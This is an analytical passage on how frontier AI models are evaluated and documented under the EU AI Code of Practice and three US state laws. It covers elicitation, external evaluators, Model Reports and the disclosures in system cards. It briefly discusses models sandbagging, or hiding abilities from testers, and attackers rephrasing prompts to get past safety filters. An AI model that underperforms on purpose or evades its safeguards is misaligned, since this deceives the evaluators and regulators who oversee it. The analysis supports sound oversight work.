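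The minimum elicitation effort depends on the attackers in the provider's risk scenario, but the appendix doesn't say how skilled or well funded they are. The Code's security rules do give figures for a non-state attacker: the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Those figures concern attacks on the provider and don't bind its evaluators, but they are a useful comparison. If the scenario involves a group with those resources, two engineers working on elicitation for two weeks are unlikely to match it.

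Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to address because the model may hide an ability however well testers prompt it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), describes several techniques that help. Testers can read the model's reasoning to distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit, or train the model further to bring out hidden behaviour. They can also examine its activations, the internal signals it produces as it works, for signs of sandbagging. None of these techniques proves that the model has no hidden abilities, but the appendix only requires the provider to minimise the risk.

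### Testing the safeguards

Because the model has reached the tier, the provider adds a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test such safeguards, including under attack, with at least state-of-the-art techniques. The more the decision to release depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the tests must be. Here the decision depends largely on the filter, so it needs thorough tests. If the model had solved only 2% of the tasks, a brief check might have been enough.

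Suppose the filter stops 99% of harmful requests. An attacker can rephrase a blocked request and try again, and with 100 independent versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. The testers therefore need to measure how much effort it takes to defeat the filter, as well as how often it stops ordinary harmful requests.

The provider must also consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective. Attackers may share a new way around the filter a month after release. And if the provider lets people download the model, they can run it without the filter, so tests of the filter would be weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

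### Staff, time and computing power

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code gives three indicative qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

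These are alternatives, so the hypothetical provider could pair a professional security tester who has no degree with an engineer who has built a well-known benchmark.

The team also needs enough access to the model, information, computing power and engineering support. Where appropriate, access to the model includes its internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards. The engineering support must be good enough to find software faults and refusals like those that lowered the model's first score. Measure 8.2 separately requires the company's management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses how to interpret that measure.

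The appendix gives 20 business days as an example of how long to allow for designing or adapting the tests, fixing them, running them and analysing the results. The Code says that at least this long "is appropriate for most" risks and methods. A provider that allows ten days is therefore not automatically in breach, but it needs a reason why its case is unusual. A new method may need more than 20 days. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has spoken of guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes.

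Time also limits the sample size. If an engineer takes a day to build one good intrusion task, a team of five needs seven working days to go from 50 tasks to 85, and 90 to go from 50 to 500. A provider that had allowed only 20 days for the whole evaluation could defend stopping at 85 tasks if the score stayed near 20%. Its case would be weaker at 27%, because 85 tasks would be far too few to show that the model was below the tier.

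### External evaluators

In addition to the provider's own testing, Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent external evaluators to test the model to the same standards, with adequate access, information and time. They need significant expertise in the risk, experience in evaluating models and suitable security, and they must agree to protect any confidential business information they see. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission.

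"Independent" means that the evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and reaches its conclusions free from the provider's control. The definition doesn't expressly rule out a fee. An evaluator with 20 clients can withstand losing one, but an evaluator that gets most of its income from a single provider is plainly dependent on it. Payment matters because, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), external evaluations typically happen when a frontier company agrees to them or commissions and pays for them. The AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, reported in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

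The Code doesn't specify how much access is adequate. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels and match each to one of the Code's standards:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box: evaluators send requests and see outputs, including from a version without refusals | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
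| 2 | Grey-box: they can also train the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Substantial | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| 3 | White-box: they can examine and change the model's internal workings | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues treat level 1 as the minimum under the Code and suggest it for minor updates or low-risk models. That may be too lenient for our provider. External evaluators must follow the rest of Appendix 3, including the rule on state-of-the-art elicitation, which mentions further training as one technique. Evaluators with only black-box access can't train the model, so if such training is part of the state of the art for cyber tests, the provider would have to offer at least that element of level 2.

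### When a provider can do less

A provider doesn't need external evaluators for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with its Model Report in the AI Office's hands. The provider must know enough about it, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

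1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which must themselves be at least state of the art. The provider may disregard a negligible margin of error and small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, to suggest a material increase in risk.

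The rule suits a smaller, cheaper version of a model the provider has already assessed. It wouldn't help the provider in our example if its new model clearly outscored the old one. The provider must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

This exemption removes the need for external evaluators, but Measure 3.2 still requires the provider to run its own evaluations of the model. The provider need not repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that remain appropriate. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The new model could stay on the market during that time without an external test, unless the provider had other grounds to restrict it.

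The other exemption applies when a provider can't find a qualified external evaluator. The provider must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then account for the missing evaluation when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. For our provider, whose model has already reached the tier, that could mean stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

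The search rule has a weak point, because the terms a provider offers affect whether anyone applies. A call that offers low pay and only a week of access may attract nobody. The AI Office could argue that Appendix 3.5 requires adequate time and resources, so a provider that never offered them hasn't searched properly. The Code doesn't say what fee would be reasonable. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for help finding and supporting evaluators, but their size alone doesn't exempt them.

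Some providers may also invoke "marginal risk" clauses, on the grounds that their model adds little danger because similar models are already available. These clauses affect whether a risk is acceptable, but they don't excuse a provider from testing for it. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that the AI Office accepts them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for proof and procedure.

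### Is the standard workable?

CSET judged in 2025 that the chapter's measures went far beyond industry practice at the time. The gap was especially wide for external testing. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs, so they tend to find only obvious problems. These evaluations took place before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, so they show how far practice had to change, but not whether 20 days is feasible.

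Evaluators also complain about limited access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope and argues that it has difficulty detecting some complex tendencies in models. Information can be just as limited. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI assured METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

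Providers have reason to limit access, because what evaluators learn could help competitors or criminals if it leaked. An evaluator who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to infer details of its design, and one who tests the safeguards may discover how to defeat them. Charnock and colleagues reply that providers can keep the model on their own servers, give evaluators temporary accounts and record what they do, as companies in other industries do with auditors. They consider level 2 clearly within reach, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle the rest. They are more cautious about level 3, which they say no external evaluator had tried on a closed model.

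The AI Office is also looking at closer access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluations. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026).

Longer evaluations also take up providers' staff time and may delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated contact person and standard terms to shorten negotiations. They add that deeper access can partly make up for a shorter test, because evaluators who see the model's probabilities need fewer runs to get a precise result. A harder problem is that the provider may keep changing the model during the 20 days, so evaluators test a different version from the one it releases. The Code's rule against duplication helps if the provider tells evaluators what it changed, because they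 could then repeat only the tests that the changes might affect.

The limited supply of qualified assessors is another practical obstacle, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that it may constrain the external testing requirement. If several providers release models in the same month, some may be unable to find an evaluator and have to use the search exemption. Providers may also think they need less outside testing than the Code requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 10% on third-party replication of its evaluations. The company said only that it "may use" additional external evaluators if it needed their expertise. Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory needs an exemption to go without external evaluators.

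*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models may lose access or face legal threats. The Code forbids retaliation against external evaluators who test a model after release and follow certain rules, and it normally bars providers from delaying their findings for more than 30 business days. Appendix 3.5 doesn't repeat these protections for tests before release. When a provider includes evaluators' reports in its Model Report, the evaluators still control the publication of their findings, subject to their confidentiality agreements.

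Drafting the internal rules is one of the easier parts. METR (2025) has published a template framework that follows the Code, with sections on evaluation teams, resources, the choice of tests and rigour. It is in the public domain, so any provider can copy it. The provider still has to judge whether 85 tasks are enough or whether another week of elicitation would raise the score.

Martino Lena objects that providers make such decisions themselves, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these choices as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her objection applies less to signatories, who must record their key decisions and their reasons for relying on a particular method, and show these records to the AI Office on request.

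## What must be documented, and what do developers disclose?

Signatories document their evaluations in a Model Report, which they give the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, and in a more detailed file, which they hand over only if the Office asks. The public may get a summary of the Model Report. Otherwise, outsiders rely on system cards, the documents many developers publish with a new model.

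### What the Model Report must contain

Measure 7.3, in the Code's text by Samwald and colleagues, requires the signatory to provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The signatory must describe the tests and tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare the scores across model versions and test settings, and with human baselines where applicable.

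For the provider whose model solved 20% of 500 intrusion tasks in the version meant for customers and 34% after better elicitation, a complete Model Report would give both scores. The 34% put the model in the higher risk tier, and without the 20% the AI Office couldn't tell how much difference the elicitation made. The human baseline might be the share of the same tasks that professional security testers solve in a day. A score of 34% is alarming if the professionals solve 30%, but much less so if they solve 95%.

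Developers can also mislead readers by reporting only tests of a model with its safeguards switched on. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that this makes a model look less dangerous than it may be once someone bypasses the safeguards. Measure 7.3 guards against this by requiring a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited.

The signatory must then describe the access and other resources it gave to its own testers and to external evaluators. The Code has no standard vocabulary for this, so a phrase like "extensive access" could cover very different arrangements. The three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose would make the descriptions easier to compare. Alternatively, the signatory can arrange for external evaluators to describe their access directly to the AI Office when the Model Report is submitted.

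Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to include any available reports by external evaluators and to explain, with reference to the qualification criteria, why it chose those evaluators. Independence is a separate requirement and not one of these criteria, so a signatory could explain its choice in full without mentioning what it pays the evaluator. If it used no external evaluators, it must show which exemption applies.

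Signatories also include external reports in the file only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A signatory could therefore keep a critical report out by negotiating a strict confidentiality agreement. It would still have trouble hiding the report's findings, because Measure 7.3 covers "all results" relevant to the risks, and Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to explain whether and how the evaluators' input affected its decision to proceed.

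Measure 7.2 also requires the provider to justify in detail why it accepts the risks and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Our provider might write that it would no longer consider the cyber risk acceptable if attackers found a reliable way past its filter. This is useful because the provider commits, before release, to the conditions that would change its assessment.

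Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail where their size and capacity require it. Any signatory may refer to information it has already given the AI Office, and may cover several models in one Model Report if the assessment of one cannot be understood without the others.

### What five transcripts can reveal

For each relevant evaluation, the signatory must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. In a hacking test, a sample could be a transcript of every command the model typed and every response it received during one attempt. The samples allow the AI Office to interpret the results independently. For example, a transcript often shows whether the model failed because the task was too hard or because a software tool crashed, which can't be determined from the score alone.

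If a flaw affects a share *p* of transcripts, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen transcripts contains it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of transcripts with the flaw | Chance of seeing it in 5 samples | Chance of seeing it in 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 67% | Almost 100% |

Whether these odds are good enough depends on how many transcripts a flaw would have to affect to change the decision. Our provider's tier begins at 30%, or 150 of the 500 tasks, and the model's first test recorded 100 successes. A flaw could hide that the model had reached the tier only if it turned at least 50 successes into failures, which is 10% of the transcripts. If a flaw affected 10% of the transcripts, a sample of five would include an affected one only 41% of the time, while a sample of 50 would almost always include one.

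Five clean transcripts are therefore weak reassurance, because about one time in 20, five samples would miss even a flaw that affects 45% of the transcripts. The minimum works better for flaws that affect several evaluations. If the provider ran ten evaluations with the same faulty tool, it would have to submit 50 transcripts in total, and the AI Office could spot the fault in any of them.

The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises the flaw. A refusal or a crashed tool is easy to see, but a model that deliberately underperforms may leave a transcript that looks like a genuine failure. The signatory draws the samples itself, and nobody can tell from five transcripts whether it drew them at random or picked five that showed no obvious flaws.

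The Code partly makes up for the low minimum. The signatory must also provide any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and must supply "a sufficiently large number" of further random samples if the AI Office asks. The transcripts already exist, so supplying more takes the signatory little effort. The AI Office could ask to choose the transcript numbers itself, which would remove the doubt about random selection, though the Code doesn't expressly give it that right. The AI Office's main constraint is likely to be the staff time needed to read the transcripts.

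### Keeping the reasons on file

Measure 10.1 requires a more detailed file, which the signatory must keep up to date and provide on request. It describes the model's architecture, how the model is integrated into AI systems, the safeguards, and the evaluations, including their strategies and results. The signatory must keep this documentation for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. The Code's minimum for records of serious incidents is five years.

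This part of the file has a basis in the AI Act itself. According to the Code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), Measure 10.1 covers the documentation duties in Section 2 of the Act's Annex XI, which apply to all providers of models with systemic risk. Meta hasn't signed the Code, but it would still have to prepare the documentation the Act requires for any such model it places on the European market.

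Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions in assessing and mitigating risk. They must keep track of their "justifications" for choosing any method they rely on to comply with the chapter, whether they regard the method as best practice, state of the art or more innovative.

This duty matters because the state of the art is hard to determine. Suppose our provider did not use the newly published elicitation method in which a second model writes advice after each failed attempt. Without recorded reasons, the AI Office would have to establish what the state of the art was on the day of the test, which experts might dispute for months. If the provider did record its reasons, the AI Office can start by asking why it thought its own method was good enough. The provider might answer that it tried the new method on 60 tasks in March and the score did not change. The AI Office can check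 that answer against the provider's logs without settling a scientific dispute. If the provider has no reasons on file, it has broken the record-keeping duty even if its test was excellent.

The duty also makes the provider do the explaining, and the provider has the most information because it knows which methods it tried and what they cost. Writing the explanation may improve the tests too, since an engineer who has to justify running only one attempt per task may realise that more are needed.

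But a provider can give sensible-sounding reasons for a weak test. It might state that it allowed one attempt per task because most customers ask only once. That is true, but attackers can try as often as they like. The AI Office could spot this mistake by reading Appendix 3. It would have more difficulty with a provider that cited three papers in favour of its method and left out a fourth that found a better one. Measure 10.1 requires reasons for the method the provider chose, not for each method it rejected. A provider can hardly argue that its method is at the forefront without comparing it with alternatives, but it chooses which ones to discuss. The AI Office therefore still needs experts in the field, though the provider's reasons give them a specific claim to start from.

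Whether a provider calls its method "best practice" or "state of the art" also matters. Measure 10.1 allows providers to justify their choices as best practice because that standard is sometimes enough for safeguards. Model evaluations must be at least state of the art, so a provider that justified its evaluation method only as best practice would come close to admitting a breach.

The wording of Measure 10.1 leaves two gaps. First, a signatory could argue that no fixed retention period applies to its justifications, because the sentence on ten-year retention refers to "documentation" and comes before the paragraph on justifications. The AI Office could reply that the Code calls for interpretation in light of its purpose, and that a signatory can't produce reasons on request if it has discarded them. Second, signatories need not keep their reasons in one place and may compile them when the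 AI Office asks. This spares them a good deal of paperwork, because the reasons for a technical choice are often scattered across emails and meeting notes. But it also makes it easier for a company to present reasons written afterwards as the ones it had at the time, unless the originals are dated.

### Who sees what

Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except those required by national security laws that apply to the signatory. These laws need not be European, so an American company could rely on American secrecy rules, most likely for tests related to nuclear weapons. The Code accounts for some of the relevant material being classified, since its examples of evaluation methods include "proxy evaluations", which stand in for such material.

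The signatory can submit the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the signatory must provide an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim version need not include the evaluation results, elicitation description or sample transcripts. A model can therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office can check the signatory's reasoning against the tests behind it. Later updates are due within five business days of the signatory's internal approval.

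| Record | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text within five business days of internal approval | Summary, if necessary |
| Model Report | Full text by market release, or up to 15 business days later | Summary, if necessary |
| External evaluators' reports | With the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows | Evaluator controls publication |
| Detailed description of evaluations | On request | No duty to publish |
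| Justifications for chosen methods | On request | No duty to publish |

Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish a summary of its Framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The signatory may remove anything that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it needn't publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

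The Code doesn't explain when publication is necessary. It probably is in some cases, because Measure 10.2 would otherwise have almost no effect. A signatory could still argue that it never is, since the AI Office already has the full text and can assess the risks itself. The better argument is that publication is useful for assessing risk in most cases, because outside experts can find mistakes that the signatory and a small public office have both missed. But that doesn't prove publication is necessary, and the signatory makes the first decision. The American state laws may also require developers to publish reports, whatever they decide in Europe.

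Developers have good reason to keep some details confidential, since a full description of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would be useful to someone who wanted one. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of public documents, give them to an independent third party and publish a statement by that party. The Code follows the first two steps, because the AI Office receives the details under the Act's confidentiality rules. But the chapter doesn't provide for the third, which would be a public statement by the AI Office that it has read a Model Report and found the testing sound. Readers of a published summary may therefore not know whether anyone has checked it.

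### What developers publish

Because the Model Reports are confidential, researchers study public documents, but they can't tell from these what the reports contain. If a system card doesn't mention elicitation, the developer may have described its elicitation fully to the AI Office or may have done none.

The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, from November 2025, compares Appendix 3.2 with the elicitation that eight companies reported for their leading models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported some of the techniques the appendix lists. The paper records "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Of those five, only xAI has signed the safety chapter.

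The three companies that reported something gave different levels of detail. Anthropic described which techniques it used in particular tests. For example, it reported rewriting prompts for weapons tests after analysing failures. OpenAI disclosed that it allowed 12 attempts on hacking challenges, but didn't specify in its system card which tests used further training, special prompts or scaffolding. Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50 attempts in its cyber tests.

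The number of attempts greatly affects what a score means, so readers can't compare the companies' scores without knowing it. If one success is enough, a model that solves a task one time in ten has about a 72% chance of being credited with solving it in 12 attempts and over a 99% chance in 50.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

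- why the test is relevant to a threat
- how the developer built and graded it
- how it elicited the model's abilities
- how the model performed
- how humans or another comparison performed
- how the developer interpreted the results

The standard assesses only the quality of the reporting. A developer could score well by describing a poor test clearly.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the system cards of OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers independently compared the published description with each criterion. All three then settled the disagreements and sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, which leaves a total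 of 23. Sixteen of these were met at least partly by at least one system card for some test, and eight of the 16 were met in full. No system card met any of the other seven.

The results for individual tests were lower. The best-documented test in the Claude 4 card met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini card met 5 of 19. In the o3 card, one test met 11 of 20 and another 8 of 22, so the same company documented some tests much better than others.

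One example in the study shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI ran a virology test in a format where the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better at solving virology laboratory problems. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in the harder format it recommends, where they must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling that hid the improvement. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so this wasn't concealment. But the system card didn't explain how the choice of format could affect the result.

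The Gemini card compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test than the model had.

Much of what the three system cards left out is information that the Code now requires in the Model Report:

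| Information | System cards in spring 2025 | Model Report under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a test question and answer | In none of the three | At least five random samples per evaluation |
| Full details of elicitation | In none of the three | Description of how the signatory elicited the model |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | In none of the three | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail |
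| Human scores on the virology test | In the o3 and Claude 4 cards | Comparison with human baselines, where applicable |
| Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | In the Gemini card only | No express requirement |

The match isn't exact, because a condition that would undermine the decision to release, such as a new attack on a filter, is different from a test score that would have led to another conclusion. Measure 7.3 doesn't mention confidence intervals, but it requires "any information relevant to understanding" the results. A signatory would therefore struggle to defend leaving out the interval around a score close to its risk tier.

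Reed and colleagues suggest that developers left these items out because published test questions may help attackers or end up in the training data of future models, and because elicitation methods may be commercially valuable. These reasons are much weaker when the reader is a regulator bound to confidentiality, so the Code can reasonably require more in the Model Report than companies have been willing to publish.

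The study covers only three system cards and one area of risk, and all three cards appeared before the Code's publication in July 2025. Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open, so the rest of the industry probably disclosed less. All three researchers helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could apply the criteria differently. Overall, they had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

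Evidence from 2026 is broader but less precise. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. One of the six graded areas, risk assessment, includes how openly a company discloses its elicitation strategy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai received an F. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, scored higher than two signatories, Mistral and xAI.

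These grades don't measure compliance with the Code. The panel saw a summary of the relevant legal duties only as background, and the risk assessment grade also reflects factors such as human uplift trials and rewards for finding security flaws. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes addressing the first problem by having third parties verify developers' safety claims, with deep, secure access to non-public information.

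Even a detailed system card may be impossible to check from outside. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depended on internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that outside users can't get. An outside researcher who got a lower score wouldn't know whether the original result was wrong or she lacked the right set-up. The analysis described similar practices as common across the industry, and found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about comparisons between models and about test data that had leaked into training.

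Developers also decide how to combine their results. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They sorted 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and gave them to 18 models. Each model received every question in four reworded forms and once inside a simulated work assignment. If a model responds safely to four of the five versions and dangerously to the fifth, its average for that question is 80%, but its worst-case score is zero. The models' safety scores were 14 to 37 points lower when the researchers counted only the worst response to each question.

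The method may explain some of that gap, because the lowest of five scores cannot exceed their average, and a human checker judged that only 83% of the sampled rewordings still tested the same harm as the original. But an attacker needs only one wording that works, so the worst case is more relevant to misuse than the average. Under Measure 7.3, the AI Office should receive both figures if both are relevant to understanding the risk, but a public summary under Measure 10.2 could give only the average.

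The researchers also asked 21 people to explore their public dashboard of the results. Twenty said they understood what the scores represented, but only ten said they understood what the scores did *not* represent. The group was small and the researchers didn't test whether people had understood correctly, but the difference suggests a published score needs a plain statement of what the test left out.

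## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

Unlike the EU Code, none of the three state laws requires developers to evaluate their models at the state of the art. All three mention standards and best practices, in wording that comes from California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. That law requires a large frontier developer to publish a Framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics. These include "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and using third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

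A developer can describe its approach to best practices without following them. Suppose it writes that its safety team reviews new standards every January and adopts those it finds useful. It must then hold the review, but it can reject every standard. Even a promise to follow industry-consensus best practices would commit it only to methods the industry already accepts, and the EU Code requires more than that for model evaluations.

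New York and Illinois copied California's ten topics almost word for word. The main difference is that New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. A single sentence about capability thresholds might be enough in California but not in New York, where the Attorney General could object to the missing detail without judging the tests. The Illinois General Assembly's enrolled act uses California's wording. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments, so the act should match the engrossed bill the Senate passed.

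None of the laws explicitly requires a developer to test its models, but some assessment is compulsory in practice. The Framework must cover the thresholds the developer uses to "identify and assess" dangerous capabilities, and the developer must summarise its assessments and their results when it releases a model. California's legislature also told courts to construe its law liberally. A developer could argue that it only has to describe its approach, whatever that is, but these provisions make that argument weak. The developer still chooses the method, and an assessment could rest largely on expert discussion.

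### How a published promise becomes a legal duty

In the earlier example, a provider's model scored 20% on 500 intrusion tasks and 34% after better elicitation. Under California's SB 53, that provider must first write and publish a Framework. In it, the provider states that it allows five attempts per task and adds stronger safeguards once a model solves 30% of the tasks, though SB 53 requires neither figure.

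SB 53 then requires the provider to comply with its own Framework, including any voluntary commitments about how it runs tests. If the Framework promises more than one attempt per task and the provider allows only one, the provider breaks California law, even though no California rule sets the number of attempts.

The provider must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. The report summarises the provider's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps the provider took under the Framework. A system card can serve as the report. The law sets no level of detail for the summaries and doesn't require the provider to describe its elicitation, so the provider could report a score of 34% without mentioning the five attempts. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which makes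 them easier to compare.

The provider may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention rule covers only redacted information, so if the number of attempts never appeared in the document, the provider has no duty under SB 53 to keep a record of it.

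Finally, the provider must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with the Framework. This rule doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The duties also cover models that a developer uses only internally. The developer must explain in its Framework how it manages the risks of such use, and every three months it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. In California, a developer may set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing, while in New York the state's new AI office has to agree to the change.

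A developer can revise its Framework, and the timing rules leave some room for abuse. It must review the Framework at least once a year and, after a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Suppose our provider sees the 34% score and raises its threshold from 30% to 40%. It could release the model the next day with lighter safeguards and disclose the change four weeks later. The Attorney General could reply that developers must comply with the Framework they publish, so the old threshold applies until the new one is public. That is the better reading, because the same sentence of the law requires the developer to comply with the Framework and to publish it, but the text doesn't settle the question.

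### The advantage of being vague

Suppose a competitor publishes a Framework that promises only "appropriate evaluations" and "proportionate safeguards", then tests an equally capable model the same way our provider does.

| What the developer does | With the specific Framework | With the vague Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Allows one attempt per task | Breach, because it promised five | Probably no breach |
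| Adds no safeguards after a score of 34% | Breach, because its threshold is 30% | Breach is hard to prove |
| Uses no external evaluators | Breach if it promised to use them | No breach if it wrote that it "may" use them |
| Claims to have followed its Framework | False if it did any of the above | Probably true |
| Publishes the 20% score and hides the 34% | Possibly misleading | Possibly misleading |

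The company that explained its testing more clearly therefore runs the greater legal risk. A lawyer for either company would suggest replacing "five attempts" with "an appropriate number of attempts". The state would have trouble objecting, at least in California and Illinois, because a general description of an approach still counts as a description.

A vague Framework doesn't help the developer in the last row of the table, because the rule on misleading statements about risk applies whatever the Framework promises. But that rule deals with concealment, and a developer that never tried better elicitation has no 34% score to conceal. It can truthfully report 20%. The rule could even discourage thorough testing, since a worrying result limits what the developer can later say in public.

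The exception for honest statements partly corrects this. Suppose the developer reports the score and also claims that its model poses no material cyber risk. If that claim is materially false, the exception applies only if the claim was reasonable as well as made in good faith. A court might ask whether a competent tester would have relied on a single attempt per task, and it could look at what other developers do. This is the closest SB 53 comes to an outside standard for evaluations. A cautious developer can largely avoid that standard by publishing scores without drawing conclusions from them.

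Defenders of these laws expect public scrutiny to supplement enforcement by the Attorney General. The findings in SB 53 state that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". A customer choosing between two coding agents can see that one developer allows five attempts and the other won't say how many. Researchers can compare Frameworks, as the Future of Life Institute already does in its index, and journalists can ask why a company left something out.

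Publicity also makes it harder for developers to make their promises vaguer over time. According to the same findings, the major developers had already adopted Frameworks voluntarily, so many of their promises predate the law. A company that now deletes "five attempts" from its Framework would probably be making a material change, so it would have to publish its reasons. It may still prefer that to risking a breach.

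Employees provide another check. California protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois has similar rules, but the amended New York act has none. These protections matter because an engineer who ran the tests knows whether the company allowed five attempts, and no outsider can tell that from a summary.

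I find the defence persuasive for broken promises and false claims, but less so for weak tests. Publicity works only if readers can recognise a weak test, and the developer decides how much of the test they see. A company that publishes little may look worse than its competitors, but that matters only if customers care about evaluations enough to switch.

### What New York gave up

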